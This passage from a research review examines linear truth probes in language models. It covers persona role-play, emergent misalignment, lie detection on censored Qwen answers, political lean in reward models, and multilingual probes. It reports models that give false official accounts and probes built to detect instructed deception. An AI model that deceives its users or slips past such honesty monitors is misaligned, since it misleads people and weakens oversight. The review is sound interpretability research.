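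A probe's scores can reverse over a longer conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B using ordinary questions and questions asked on an "opposite day", when the model is supposed to give wrong answers. They included the opposite-day questions to stop the probe from simply following the expected answer. They then replayed a conversation in which a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Scores for questions about the subject of the conversation reversed, while scores for general science questions stayed about the same.

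A science-fiction story presented as a story had a much weaker effect. Probe scores may therefore depend on whether the model is playing a role or only reading about one. Lampinen and colleagues also found that the scores moved back and forth during a scripted argument between two models about whether they are conscious.

### False claims that a period believed

None of these experiments systematically separates a population's beliefs from the truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, by Sturgeon, Africa and Black, comes closer by comparing two kinds of false claim. The first kind is what the character or people of the time believed. For Charles Darwin in 1882, one example is that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light waves. The second kind covers the same topics, but people of the time would have rejected it. Because both kinds are false, a probe that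 detects only truth should score them alike, whichever character the model plays.

Ten of the 15 main characters, or personas, are historical people, including Thucydides, Ibn al-Haytham, Ada Lovelace, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon. The other five are invented types, such as a Victorian spiritualist and a 1930s radio engineer. For each persona, Claude wrote 120 statements of each kind, half about the persona's own field and half about general knowledge of the period. Other sets contained truths that people of the period accepted and truths that they rejected.

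Sturgeon and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the main tests on Qwen 3 8B. They gave the models a persona in four ways:

- a system prompt describing the character, the period and the limits of the character's knowledge;
- up to 32 biographical questions with answers in the first person, which never named the character;
- finetuning on 300 answers written in character;
- Open Character Training, which trains a model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character, and then on descriptions of itself as that character.

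For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, in this case bad medical advice, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on the simple statements that Marks and Tegmark had used. To compare models, they converted each raw score s to a common scale,

calibrated score = (s − m_F) / (m_T − m_F),

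where m_F and m_T are the average scores of false and true reference statements. A score of 0 is typical of a false statement and 1 of a true one.

### Playing a character and believing the claims

After finetuning on in-character answers, the Llama models answered 98.4% of questions about their identity in character, but the scores of falsehoods that people of the period believed rose by only 0.05 on average. In Qwen, they rose by 0.04.

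After this training, the believed falsehoods had an average score of 0.43 in Llama, compared with 0.86 for truths that the period accepted. The finetuning had raised the score for believed falsehoods by 0.05, from about 0.38, and believed and rejected falsehoods had similar scores in the original model. The score of 0.43 therefore probably reflects how the probe handles this kind of statement more than partial belief by the character.

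The personas did have a small selective effect. Sturgeon and colleagues measured it with what they call the protection gap:

gap = (change in score for believed falsehoods) − (change in score for rejected falsehoods).

At layer 56 of Llama, the gap was 0.86 with a system prompt and 0.93 after in-character finetuning, and it was positive for all 15 personas. These figures seem to be raw probe scores, so they can't be compared with the rise of 0.05. At layer 30, the gap after finetuning was only about 0.08 on a scale from the average rejected falsehood to the average accepted truth.

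Part of this effect may not depend on the particular character. With the biographical questions, the gap in Llama was 0.88 for facts about the right person, 0.67 for facts about other people in the set, and about 0.35 for encyclopedia facts. In Qwen, the average gap was positive only for facts about the right person. The Llama figures are weak evidence, though, because they come from layer 30, where Sturgeon and colleagues found that their probe did no better than guessing on ordinary statements in chat format.

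More intensive training had larger effects. The table also includes two tests of the model's answers, both starting with a conversation in which the model had asserted the false claim. In one, the researchers then told the model that many experts disagreed, and in the other they asked it a question whose answer depended on the claim.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
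|---|---|---|---|
| In-character finetuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 at layer 30, 0.201 at layer 56 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 for historical-evil claims | 56% | 82% |

The historical-evil claims deny atrocities such as the Holocaust or praise people responsible for them. Scores for ordinary false statements barely moved in the misaligned Llama model, so the shift of 0.28 doesn't come from a general loss of accuracy. But in its answers the model also defended ordinary falsehoods at high rates, so its defense of any particular claim partly reflects a general tendency to defend claims.

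Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's worldview. The small shift after in-character finetuning supports the claim about role-play. The amount of training does not explain the difference, because a model finetuned on Ada Lovelace's answers shifted by 0.17 and a misaligned one by 0.44 when both had 7,049 examples.

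The contrast between Open Character Training and emergent misalignment is less clear. The shift at layer 56 was 0.201 for Open Character Training and 0.28 for emergent misalignment, but the first is a protection gap and the second is the rise in the scores of a different set of falsehoods, so they aren't quite the same measure. Open Character Training also lowered the scores of truths that the period rejected, which prompts and in-character finetuning did not significantly do. The models trained this way denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model.

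### Retraining a probe after finetuning

Finetuning can change the truth direction, so a probe trained on the original model may give wrong results on the finetuned one. A retrained probe avoids that problem but may learn a different property. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore scored the finetuned models with both the original and the retrained probes.

In Llama at layer 56, the old and new directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82 after in-character finetuning, 0.58 after emergent misalignment and 0.40 after Open Character Training. A large rotation is therefore not unique to emergent misalignment. Sturgeon and colleagues take the larger rotation as a sign that emergent misalignment goes deeper than in-character finetuning, but they compare the 0.58 with a similarity of about 0.97 measured at layer 30. Cosine similarity is also a poor guide to how similarly two probes score statements.

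For claims denying atrocities, the misaligned Llama model's scores shifted by 0.29 with a retrained probe and by 0.48 with the old probe and the old reference scores, so retraining did not create the shift.

For Open Character Training, the result depends heavily on which probe and reference scores are used. At layer 56 of Llama, the protection gap was 0.20 with a retrained probe, 0.04 with the old probe and old reference scores, and 0.39 with the old direction and new reference scores.

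An invented example shows how the last two can differ so much. Suppose that before training, false reference statements score 0, true ones score 10, and believed and rejected falsehoods score the same. After training, the reference statements score 0 and 1, and believed falsehoods score 0.4 more than rejected ones. That gap is 0.4/10 = 0.04 on the old scale and 0.4/1 = 0.4 on the new one. Believed falsehoods have moved only slightly, but the gap is ten times larger on the new scale because the distance between ordinary true and false statements has shrunk to a tenth of what it was.

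Something similar probably happened here. Adding a constant to every score would not change the gap, so the old direction must separate true and false reference statements much less after Open Character Training. Sturgeon and colleagues treat the low value of 0.04 as a calibration problem and the shift as real movement towards truth. Their reading is reasonable, but the larger value partly reflects a weaker probe. Reporting the distance between the reference averages before and after training would show how much of the increase comes from the weaker probe.

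### A separate direction for what a period accepted

Sturgeon and colleagues used the same statements to test whether the model represents a period's beliefs separately from truth. They trained another linear probe to separate falsehoods that were believed at the time from ones that were rejected, and it was 95.2% accurate. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003).

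The truth probe's raw scores support the same conclusion. They averaged 0.41 for truths that the period accepted, −1.10 for falsehoods it believed and −0.97 for falsehoods it rejected. In terms of the earlier two-feature example, the probe gives almost no weight to whether a past population believed a claim.

However, the new probe may have learned more than endorsement. Claude's instructions specified superseded theories and common misconceptions of the time for the believed falsehoods, and invented events, wrong facts and errors that people had already corrected for the rejected ones. A probe could tell many of these apart by recognising well-known old theories.

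Being nearly perpendicular also doesn't make the two directions independent in practice. Let v be the endorsement direction, scaled to length 1, and θ the truth direction. Removing v from the activations reduces the difference in truth score between believed and rejected falsehoods by

(θ·v) × (their difference along v).

The first factor is small, but the second can be large because v was chosen to separate these two groups. When Sturgeon and colleagues removed the endorsement direction after Open Character Training, the protection gap shrank to 61% of its original size in Llama and 78% in Qwen, so a considerable part of the gap depended on that direction.

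### Coherence and likelihood

Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. This matters especially for the protection gap, because a persona changes what text is likely next. A prompt about Darwin makes a sentence about the aether more likely and an invented claim about Victorian history less so. A probe slightly sensitive to likelihood would then show a positive gap even if the model's assessment of both claims had not changed.

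Models finetuned in character defended about 7% of claims with probe scores one standard deviation below the average, and 27% of those one standard deviation above it. This does not rule out that the probe measures plausibility, because a model may also be readier to defend a claim that sounds plausible. To remove differences in plausibility that existed before training, Sturgeon and colleagues used the change in score during training instead of the score itself. The relationship was weaker but remained. However, training can also change how plausible a claim is for the character.

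A better test would measure the probability of each statement with and without the persona, then compare believed and rejected falsehoods whose probabilities changed by the same amount. If the gap between the two groups disappeared, likelihood would be the simpler explanation. The finding that prompts and in-character finetuning shift the probe's output only slightly is better supported, because a probe that mainly tracked what the character was likely to say should have shifted much more.

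### Past periods and living populations

Past periods suit this kind of experiment because later science has settled many of the questions people then got wrong. But most of the model's training text about the aether treats it as a mistake, whereas living groups write texts that assert their own beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues also used language models to write and check the statements, so the labels reflect what a modern model classifies as typical of a period. Researchers could ask a living population directly.

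Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, studied the beliefs of living groups by asking models to respond as an American liberal Democrat or an American conservative Republican. They trained probes on uncontroversial statements from Wikipedia articles, with no persona given to the model. They applied the probes to 360 disputed claims on 12 topics, including climate change, the COVID-19 pandemic and election fraud. GPT-5-mini predicted which side would endorse each claim.

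In Llama 3.1 8B, the logistic probe remained accurate on ordinary facts under both personas, but its scores for disputed claims changed. For claims that liberals were expected to endorse, its median probability of "true" was 86% without a persona, 98% with the liberal persona and well below 50% with the conservative one. Conservative claims also scored higher under the conservative persona, although the probe still classified many of them as false. In Gemma 3 4B, the logistic probe's scores for conservative claims moved in the opposite direction.

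This seems to conflict with the finding that historical role-play is shallow, but the two experiments used different activations. Kozlowski and colleagues probed the last token before the model's answer, where the score may reflect the answer the model is about to give. Sturgeon and colleagues probed the end of the statement. The political claims are also more open to dispute, so their scores may be easier to change than those of theories rejected in nearly all modern text.

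In all the experiments, a short prompt has little effect on how a probe separates settled truths from falsehoods. A past period's errors are now settled falsehoods, so results about them probably apply better to superseded science than to the beliefs of a living culture. Scoring the historical and political claims at both positions in the same model would show how much of the difference comes from the claims.

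## Politically contested and censored subjects

Asking a model to take a political side can change a probe's scores for disputed claims. Political subjects cause problems even without this prompt, because the developer may have trained the model to give an official account, and the people labelling the test claims may favour one side. In the main experiment on censored subjects, probes caught most untruthful answers, but the probe for the larger of the two models also flagged 43% of the truthful ones. Experiments on American politics show that scores can favour one side's views, but most of these experiments include value judgements, so favouring one side isn't necessarily an error.

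### Suppressed knowledge

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on subjects censored in China. The models often refuse or evade questions about these subjects, or answer them falsely. For example, when asked how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur traditions, Qwen3-32B replied that the government had always protected those traditions, though it occasionally answers questions about the Uyghurs truthfully.

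A good probe should treat suppressed knowledge differently from absorbed misinformation. After Slocum and colleagues planted a plausible falsehood in a model, the model's answers and the probe's scores usually both marked it as true, which is a model error. A censored model may have learned the true account from ordinary text and been trained later not to give it. Its answer is then false, but its activations may still represent the truth, so the probe should disagree with the answer, and scoring the official account as true is a probe error.

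This only applies if the model knows the truth. Casademunt and colleagues say they preferred questions that the models sometimes answer truthfully, but their selection method doesn't guarantee this. GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 topics, including the Great Leap Forward, Tibet, Taiwan and COVID. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 for false to 100 for accurate, with 50 for a refusal. Casademunt and colleagues kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, so a question that Qwen3-32B always answered falsely would have been among the first chosen. They used 10 of these questions to tune their methods and 90 for the test.

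The test answers are better evidence that the models had the knowledge. Over ten answers to each question, Qwen3-32B stated 69% of the reference facts more often than it contradicted them, and did the reverse for 22%. For the smaller model, the share of facts stated more often than contradicted was only 26%, but it rose to 73% after further training on material unrelated to the censored subjects. The smaller model must therefore have contained much more of the knowledge than its answers usually showed. After this training, it still mostly contradicted 20% of the facts, and it may never have learned some of these.

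### An instruction to deceive as training data

Casademunt and colleagues trained their probes on 306 pairs of examples about other subjects. Both examples in a pair contain the same statement, for instance that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal. The user has told the model to give accurate information in one example and false information in the other.

The statement is identical in both examples, so the probe can't use its truth to tell them apart and has to rely on whatever effect the instruction has on the activations. Casademunt and colleagues describe the pairs as factual accuracy data, and take the probes' success on censored answers as further evidence that the models represent the truth of what they say. The result could instead mean that censored answers resemble answers given under an instruction to deceive. Such a probe may still be a useful lie detector, but its success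 is only indirect evidence of a truth direction.

They tried ten wordings of the instruction, because earlier research had found that the performance of such probes depends mostly on the wording. They tested each wording at every layer and kept the best combination for each model. For Qwen3-32B, this was layer 47 with "Your role is to provide factual and accurate information" and its opposite. For the smaller model, it was layer 20 with instructions to pretend to be someone who always provides accurate information or someone who often spreads misinformation.

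They chose these settings using three validation sets. The table gives the AUROC on each, with dishonest or false answers expected to score higher.

| Validation set | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive and honest role-play | 0.791 | 0.817 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.606 | 0.527 |
| Answers to the ten tuning questions on censored subjects | 0.553 | 0.555 |

The probes score close to chance on TruthfulQA and the tuning questions, even though Casademunt and colleagues used these sets to choose the settings. An error in their code is unlikely, because the same method scored 0.963 on the role-play set with Llama 3.3 70B, in line with earlier work. The probes seem to detect deliberate deception much better than common misconceptions.

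### How well the probes caught censored answers

Casademunt and colleagues tested the probes on the 90 test questions, with each probe's threshold set so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary chat answers. They compared the probes with two ways of asking the model about its answers. In one, they showed the model its answer as if another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate, unbiased and not evasive. In the other, they asked the model whether its last answer had contained anything inaccurate or biased. They also had GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, judge the answers.

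The table gives the percentages of untruthful and of truthful answers that each method flagged as untruthful. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of untruthful answers flagged and the percentage of truthful answers not flagged, so guessing gives 50%.

| Model tested | Method | Untruthful answers flagged | Truthful answers flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Probe | 85.7% | 43.0% | 71.3% |
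| Qwen3-32B | Judging the answer as another model's | 80.9% | 8.3% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Asked about its own last answer | 77.6% | 27.0% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini | 89.8% | 6.1% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Probe | 68.7% | 3.2% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Judging the answer as another model's | 95.5% | 29.0% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Asked about its own last answer | 20.5% | 51.6% | 34.4% |
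| Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1% | 6.5% | 96.3% |

Casademunt and colleagues conclude that probes are an alternative that uses less compute and gives comparable results. This is fair for the smaller model, but in Qwen3-32B the probe was 15 points less accurate than the model's own judgement of the answer.

In Qwen3-32B, the threshold produced false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat answers but on 43% of truthful answers about censored subjects. The probe may respond to the sensitive subject, or to official-sounding language that the model uses even when its facts are right. Setting the threshold on truthful political answers would reduce the false alarms, but the probe would then miss more untruthful answers.

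The smaller model's low false-alarm rate is less certain than it looks. Judging from its percentages, this model probably gave only about 31 truthful answers, so 3.2% would be a single answer. The probe's AUROC was also higher on the test questions than the 0.555 it scored on the tuning questions. If it flags 68.7% of untruthful answers and 3.2% of truthful ones, then in at least 0.687 × 0.968 ≈ 67% of pairs the untruthful answer is above the threshold and the truthful one below it, so the test AUROC must be at least about 0.67. The ten tuning questions are probably too few for a reliable estimate, especially as this model gave very few truthful answers to them.

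The way Casademunt and colleagues labelled the answers also somewhat favours asking the model over using a probe. Gemini 3 Flash scored each answer's honesty from 0 to 100 and checked the answer against the reference facts. A truthful answer had to score above 50, mention more than half the facts and contradict none. An untruthful one scored 50 or less and mentioned at most half the facts, whether or not it contradicted any. Answers that fit neither definition were left out. An evasive answer made up entirely of true sentences could therefore count as untruthful. A model asked to look for evasion can catch such an answer, but a probe that detects false statements should not flag it. The researchers report that stricter and looser definitions gave qualitatively similar results.

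### Reference facts from another model

Casademunt and colleagues compiled a list of true facts for each question. GPT-4.1-mini, a model from the US developer OpenAI, answered each question 20 times, and GPT-5.2 extracted the factual claims. Gemini 3 Flash, from the US company Google, then checked whether the claims that appeared at least three times were correct. This left more than 1,500 reference facts.

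The repetition rule removes occasional inventions, but not errors that GPT-4.1-mini makes consistently. How much the second check adds depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose 5% of the claims are false and the checker accepts one false claim in ten and nearly all the true ones. Only about 0.5% of the final list will be false if the models' errors are independent, but the figure could stay close to 5% if both models learned the same errors from similar text. Gemini 3 Flash also graded the answers against the list, so any bias it has could affect both the facts and the grades.

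Many of the reference facts are hardly in dispute. For example, the Chinese authorities themselves said that they had charged the writer Liu Xiaobo with inciting subversion of state power. Others are partly interpretation, such as the claim that the lack of a transparent investigation after an incident at a Hong Kong metro station in August 2019 further entrenched public suspicion. This is a judgement about what changed public opinion, and historians could reasonably disagree about it without either side lying.

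The reported accuracy therefore partly measures agreement with an account that two American models share. Such agreement is a good substitute for truth where documents or both governments confirm the facts, but a poor one for causes, motives and responsibility. The problem is worse because GPT-5.2 was told to provide only politically sensitive facts that Chinese models were likely to censor, and to exclude commonly known ones.

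Comparisons between methods are more reliable than the absolute figures because every method was scored against the same labels. The exception is GPT-4.1-mini, which Casademunt and colleagues treat as an upper bound. It supplied the facts, so its accuracies of 92% and 96% partly reflect agreement with itself. Reporting results separately for documented events and for interpretations, and naming a source for each fact, would show how much the probe's accuracy depends on the American models' account.

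### Truthfulness training and political lean

A classifier trained on a truthfulness dataset may favour one political side even if the dataset's labels are uncontroversial. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, using reward models rather than activation probes. A reward model is a language model trained to give a text a single score, which developers use to train other models towards better answers. Training a reward model changes the language model's weights, while training a probe leaves them unchanged, so a political lean in a reward model is only indirect evidence of what a probe would do.

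Fulay and colleagues first tested three existing reward models trained on human preferences, and all three scored left-leaning statements higher on average. Human preferences could easily include political ones. To reduce this influence, they trained new reward models to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets:

- TruthfulQA;
- FEVER, which contains claims about people, places and other entities from Wikipedia;
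- SciQ, a set of science questions;
- 4,000 simple true and false statements written by GPT-4 and Gemini.

Political content made up about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets, and the political content that was found was removed. The starting models were Pythia models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and each size was trained on each dataset five times with different splits of the data.

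They then scored 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset. The lean was usually stronger in larger models.

Style might explain the reward models' lean if false statements and right-leaning ones shared certain words. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained simple classifiers that used only sequences of one to three words. The classifier trained on the machine-written statements leaned similarly, so style probably matters for that dataset. For the other three datasets, the classifiers' lean had no clear relationship to the reward models' lean. A subtler difference in tone could still contribute, because the same model wrote both sides of the political pairs.

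The lean might also come from Pythia's original training text, since these models had no previous training on human preferences. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) supports this possibility. It reports that policy recommendations from base models, which have had no assistant training, also mostly leaned left, though generally less than those from chat models. This evidence depends on another language model's judgment of which recommendations were left-leaning.

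The lean varied by topic. The table shows the estimated score for right-leaning statements minus that for left-leaning ones, calculated by adding the overall and topic effects in Fulay and colleagues' regression. The two columns use different scales, so only the signs and the order of topics within each column are comparable.

| Topic | Trained on truthfulness data | Trained on human preferences |
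|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 | −0.67 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 | −0.86 |
| Climate change | −0.07 | −1.37 |
| Taxation | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 | −0.48 |

The truth-trained models do not seem to lean left mainly because left-leaning statements are more often true. If that were the main reason, their lean should be especially strong on climate change, where the science is well established. But their lean on climate was not significantly different from their overall lean, and it was much stronger on labour unions. A non-exhaustive search found later papers that cite the result, but no direct replication of the truth-trained models.

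### Partisan facts and value judgements

Most of the printed examples from the political pairs are value judgements, such as whether abortion should be legal or whether the government should regulate businesses more. Evidence can inform these judgements, but they have no agreed true or false label. Fulay and colleagues therefore show that truthfulness training can produce a political lean, but they do not show that it produces factual errors.

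Other claims are partisan but have a factual answer. For example, Kozlowski and colleagues used the disputed claim that massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 US election. Courts and election officials examined it and found no evidence for it, so a probe should score it as false even though many people on one side believe it.

Equal average scores for the two sides are the wrong goal for such claims. Suppose that a test contains 100 claims popular on the left, of which 70 are true, and 100 popular on the right, of which 50 are true. A perfect probe that gives 1 to every true claim and 0 to every false one will average 0.70 for the left and 0.50 for the right. To find a bias, researchers should compare claims with the same label:

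lean on true claims = (average score of true claims popular on the right) − (average score of true claims popular on the left),

and likewise for false claims. Both differences are zero for the perfect probe.

Kozlowski and colleagues' 360 claims are labelled by which political side is expected to endorse them, but not by whether they are true. When the model was given no persona, liberal claims scored high, which matched the model's answers. Without truth labels, these scores could reflect accurate judgements, a political lean or both.

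They also trained probes on moral judgements, using 8,000 everyday actions such as lying to a supervisor about being ill. The probes were about 99% accurate on new actions of this kind. They applied the same probes to 300 disputed actions on subjects such as abortion and gun ownership. For actions that conservatives were expected to endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3% to 21% under a liberal persona and 67% to 97% under a conservative one, depending on the type of probe. High accuracy on everyday morality therefore doesn't make a probe neutral on disputed values. A truthfulness probe would also score statements about these values, unless its designers added a third category for claims that are neither true nor false.

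### Political viewpoint and truth directions

Researchers have found directions for political viewpoint using the same methods as for truth. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) describes a probe trained on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, it distinguished Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUROC of 0.935. Because the tweets were labelled by the politician's party, the probe may rely partly on names, slogans or favourite subjects rather than on opinions.

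A political direction may also combine general and topic-specific features, much as truth directions do. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) finetuned four models to change their political stance on six topics and distinguished general political neurons from topic-specific ones.

Evidence on whether political and truth directions overlap is mostly indirect. Kozlowski and colleagues built axes from pairs of opposite words, such as "liberal" and "conservative" or "good" and "bad", and measured where 9,493 common words fell on them. In Llama 3.1 8B with no system prompt, words' positions on the liberal–conservative and good–bad axes were almost uncorrelated (0.02). Under a liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" (0.75). Under a conservative persona, words closer to "conservative" were also closer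 to "good" (0.79). The relation between political and evaluative directions can thus depend on the prompt. This is only indirect evidence about truth directions, because the axes describe single words and "good" does not mean "true".

A non-exhaustive search found no experiment that compared a partisan direction with a truth direction on the same factual claims. Researchers could score claims that have both a truth label and a known partisan following with a truth probe, then remove the partisan direction from the activations and score the claims again with the same probe. If the probe's partisan lean on equally true claims shrank while AUROC within each side stayed the same, the probe had been using political viewpoint as a cue. If AUROC also fell, the partisan direction would carry some of the information the probe uses to separate true claims from false ones.

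## The same claims in different languages and cultures

Political claims make poor test cases because people dispute their labels. Uncontroversial claims, such as that Colorado borders Wyoming, avoid this problem, and translating them doesn't change whether they are true. In experiments with translated claims, a model's own true-or-false answers are less accurate outside English, especially in small models, while a probe trained in the same language as the claims loses much less accuracy. There is weaker evidence that a probe trained in English works in other languages. These experiments also reveal little about culture, because the translated claims are still about the same people and places.

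### One set of claims in eight languages

*Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 1,500 claims, half of them true. Each claim exists in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. The claims come from BMLAMA-53, a multilingual collection of facts. The false claims have the same form as the true ones but name the wrong thing, as in "Croatia shares border with Bulgaria". Every claim follows one of 18 sentence templates, and 1,098 of the claims are about twin cities, shared borders or official languages, although Ahmad and colleagues describe the set as a mixture of encyclopedic facts and claims of the kind that fact-checkers judge.

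Ahmad and colleagues asked the model, in each claim's own language, whether the claim was true or false. The read-out was the model's score for "TRUE" minus its score for "FALSE", with both words in English whatever the prompt's language. They used 750 claims for fitting and the other 750 for testing. They kept each claim in the same half in every language, so no test claim was a translation of one used for fitting.

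The read-out's mean AUROC was 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other languages, a gap of 0.046 before rounding. The two smallest models account for most of the gap. Llama-3B scored 0.857 in English but only 0.523 in Arabic, which is little better than guessing. Mistral-7B scored 0.834 in English, 0.646 in Portuguese and 0.585 in Arabic.

A low score in one language can also come from a software fault. DeepSeek-67B at first scored 0.501 in Chinese and 0.517 in Russian because a faulty tokenizer deleted all non-Latin text, so the model received the same empty prompt every time. With a working tokenizer, it scored 0.855 and 0.876. When a probe scores near chance in one language, a sensible first step is to check that the text reaches the model.

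### Information that the model's answer leaves out

Ahmad and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on Llama-3B's activations for claims in each language. The Arabic probe had an AUROC of 0.871, while the read-out scored 0.523 in Arabic. This is good evidence that the Arabic activations contain the information, but it does not show that an English-trained probe could find it there, because they never tested one language's probe on another.

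They used the probes to divide the gap into two parts. Let P be the AUROC of the probe trained in a language and R that of the read-out, with "en" for English and "x" for the average of the other languages. Then

R_en − R_x = (P_en − P_x) + [(P_x − R_x) − (P_en − R_en)].

The first part is how much less information a probe can recover outside English than in English. The part in square brackets is how much more information the model loses between its activations and its answer outside English than in English.

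| | English | Other languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.935 | 0.910 | 0.026 |
| Lost between probe and read-out | 0.066 | 0.086 | 0.021 |
| Read-out | 0.870 | 0.823 | 0.046 |

The figures don't add up exactly because of rounding. By this measure, a little over half of the gap comes from information that the model encodes less well, and the rest comes from information that it encodes but doesn't use in its answer.

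DeepSeek-67B's published average of 0.861 outside English seems to be wrong, because it matches the model's scores in the individual languages only if Arabic (0.642) is left out. With Arabic, the average is 0.830. If the probe average already includes Arabic, this correction raises the mean gap for all eight models to about 0.050 and the read-out's part of it to about 0.024, which is still roughly half.

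The size of each part is also uncertain for other reasons. The probe has the advantage of having learned from labelled claims, and subtracting the English difference removes that advantage only if it is equally large in every language. The English answer words may also make the task harder when the rest of the prompt is in Arabic. Some of the read-out's loss could therefore come from the answer format, and Ahmad and colleagues tried only one.

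Awkward translations could explain some of the information that seems to be missing. BMLAMA inserts names into its templates without changing their endings, so the Polish version of the claim about Croatia ends in "z Bułgaria", where Polish grammar requires "z Bułgarią". Haller and colleagues found that AUROC falls on strangely worded statements even after they retrained the probe. The lower probe score in Polish may therefore be partly due to the ungrammatical wording.

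### Rotating one language onto another

If the model encodes truth in Arabic but along a different direction, moving the Arabic activations to where the English ones would be should improve its answers. Ahmad and colleagues do this with a shift and a rotation, which they calculate from claims that exist in both languages. For one layer, the steps are:

1. Run each claim through the model in both languages and record the activation at the position where the answer begins.
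2. Subtract each language's mean activation (μ_ar for Arabic, μ_en for English). Put the centred Arabic activations in the rows of a matrix A and the English ones in B, with the same claim in the same row.
3. Compute M = AᵀB and split it by singular value decomposition into M = UΣVᵀ. U and V only rotate or reflect vectors, while Σ only stretches them.
4. Leave out the stretching and set R = UVᵀ. Of all the matrices that preserve lengths and angles, this one brings AR closest to B in total squared distance.
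5. When the model processes a new Arabic claim, replace its activation h with (h − μ_ar)R + μ_en and let the remaining layers run as usual.

They illustrate this with four claims in three dimensions and a read-out that uses only the first coordinate.

| Claim | English | Arabic | Arabic minus its mean | After rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (2, 1, 0) | (4, 7, 0) | (−1, 2, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
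| True | (2, −1, 0) | (6, 7, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | (2, −1, 0) |
| False | (−2, 1, 0) | (4, 3, 0) | (−1, −2, 0) | (−2, 1, 0) |
| False | (−2, −1, 0) | (6, 3, 0) | (1, −2, 0) | (−2, −1, 0) |

In English, the true claims score 2 and the false ones −2. In Arabic, the true claims score 4 and 6, and so do the false ones, so the read-out has an AUROC of 0.5. The second coordinate still clearly separates them, because it is 7 for true claims and 3 for false ones.

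The Arabic mean is (5, 5, 0). Multiplying the centred matrices gives

M = [0, −4, 0; 16, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0],

with semicolons between the rows. Its singular values, the amounts of stretching, are 16, 4 and 0. Replacing each of them with 1 leaves a rotation that turns (a, b, c) into (b, −a, c). This puts every Arabic claim exactly where its English version is. The English mean is zero here, so no further shift is necessary. Subtracting the mean without rotating would not have helped, because the true claims would then score −1 and 1, and so would the false ones.

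The same example shows why the Arabic probe's success doesn't extend to an English one. A probe trained on the English claims would put all its weight on the first coordinate and would do no better than chance on the Arabic claims. After the rotation, it would classify them all correctly. The method could therefore let researchers use a truthfulness probe in a new language without labelled claims in that language. Ahmad and colleagues corrected only the model's own answers, but their data would be enough to test this use too.

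Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so 750 pairs of claims leave the rotation undetermined in most directions. This mattered little in the two models that Ahmad and colleagues checked. Those directions held less than 2% of the squared length of new activations, and a different rotation that fitted the pairs equally well changed AUROC by less than 0.001. They apply the correction at up to three layers, adding one at a time the layer that most improves AUROC on the fitting claims. Choosing the layers requires truth labels, though calculating the rotation doesn't.

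### How well the correction worked

The correction raised Llama-3B's AUROC in Arabic from 0.523 to 0.841 and Mistral-7B's in Portuguese from 0.646 to 0.896. AUROC rose in 51 of the 56 combinations of model and language, and the largest fall was 0.005. Of the claims a model judged correctly in English, the share it misjudged in another language fell from 15.7% to 12.3%.

Ahmad and colleagues report that the correction closed 75% of the gap on average. This average also excludes the Arabic result for DeepSeek-67B. Including it lowers the share of that model's gap that the correction closed from the reported 80% to about 22%, and the average to about 68%. Llama-3B's improvement in Arabic is unusual too, since Mistral-7B improved only from 0.585 to 0.674 and DeepSeek-67B from 0.642 to 0.658.

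The table shows the main control experiments, averaged over all models and the seven languages other than English.

| Change to the activations | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.820 |
| Shift and rotation | 0.853 |
| Rotation only | 0.844 |
| Shift only | 0.834 |
| Correct rotation at the wrong layer | 0.793 |
| Any linear map fitted to the same pairs | 0.786 |
| Random rotation | 0.658 |
| Rotation fitted to mismatched pairs | 0.621 |

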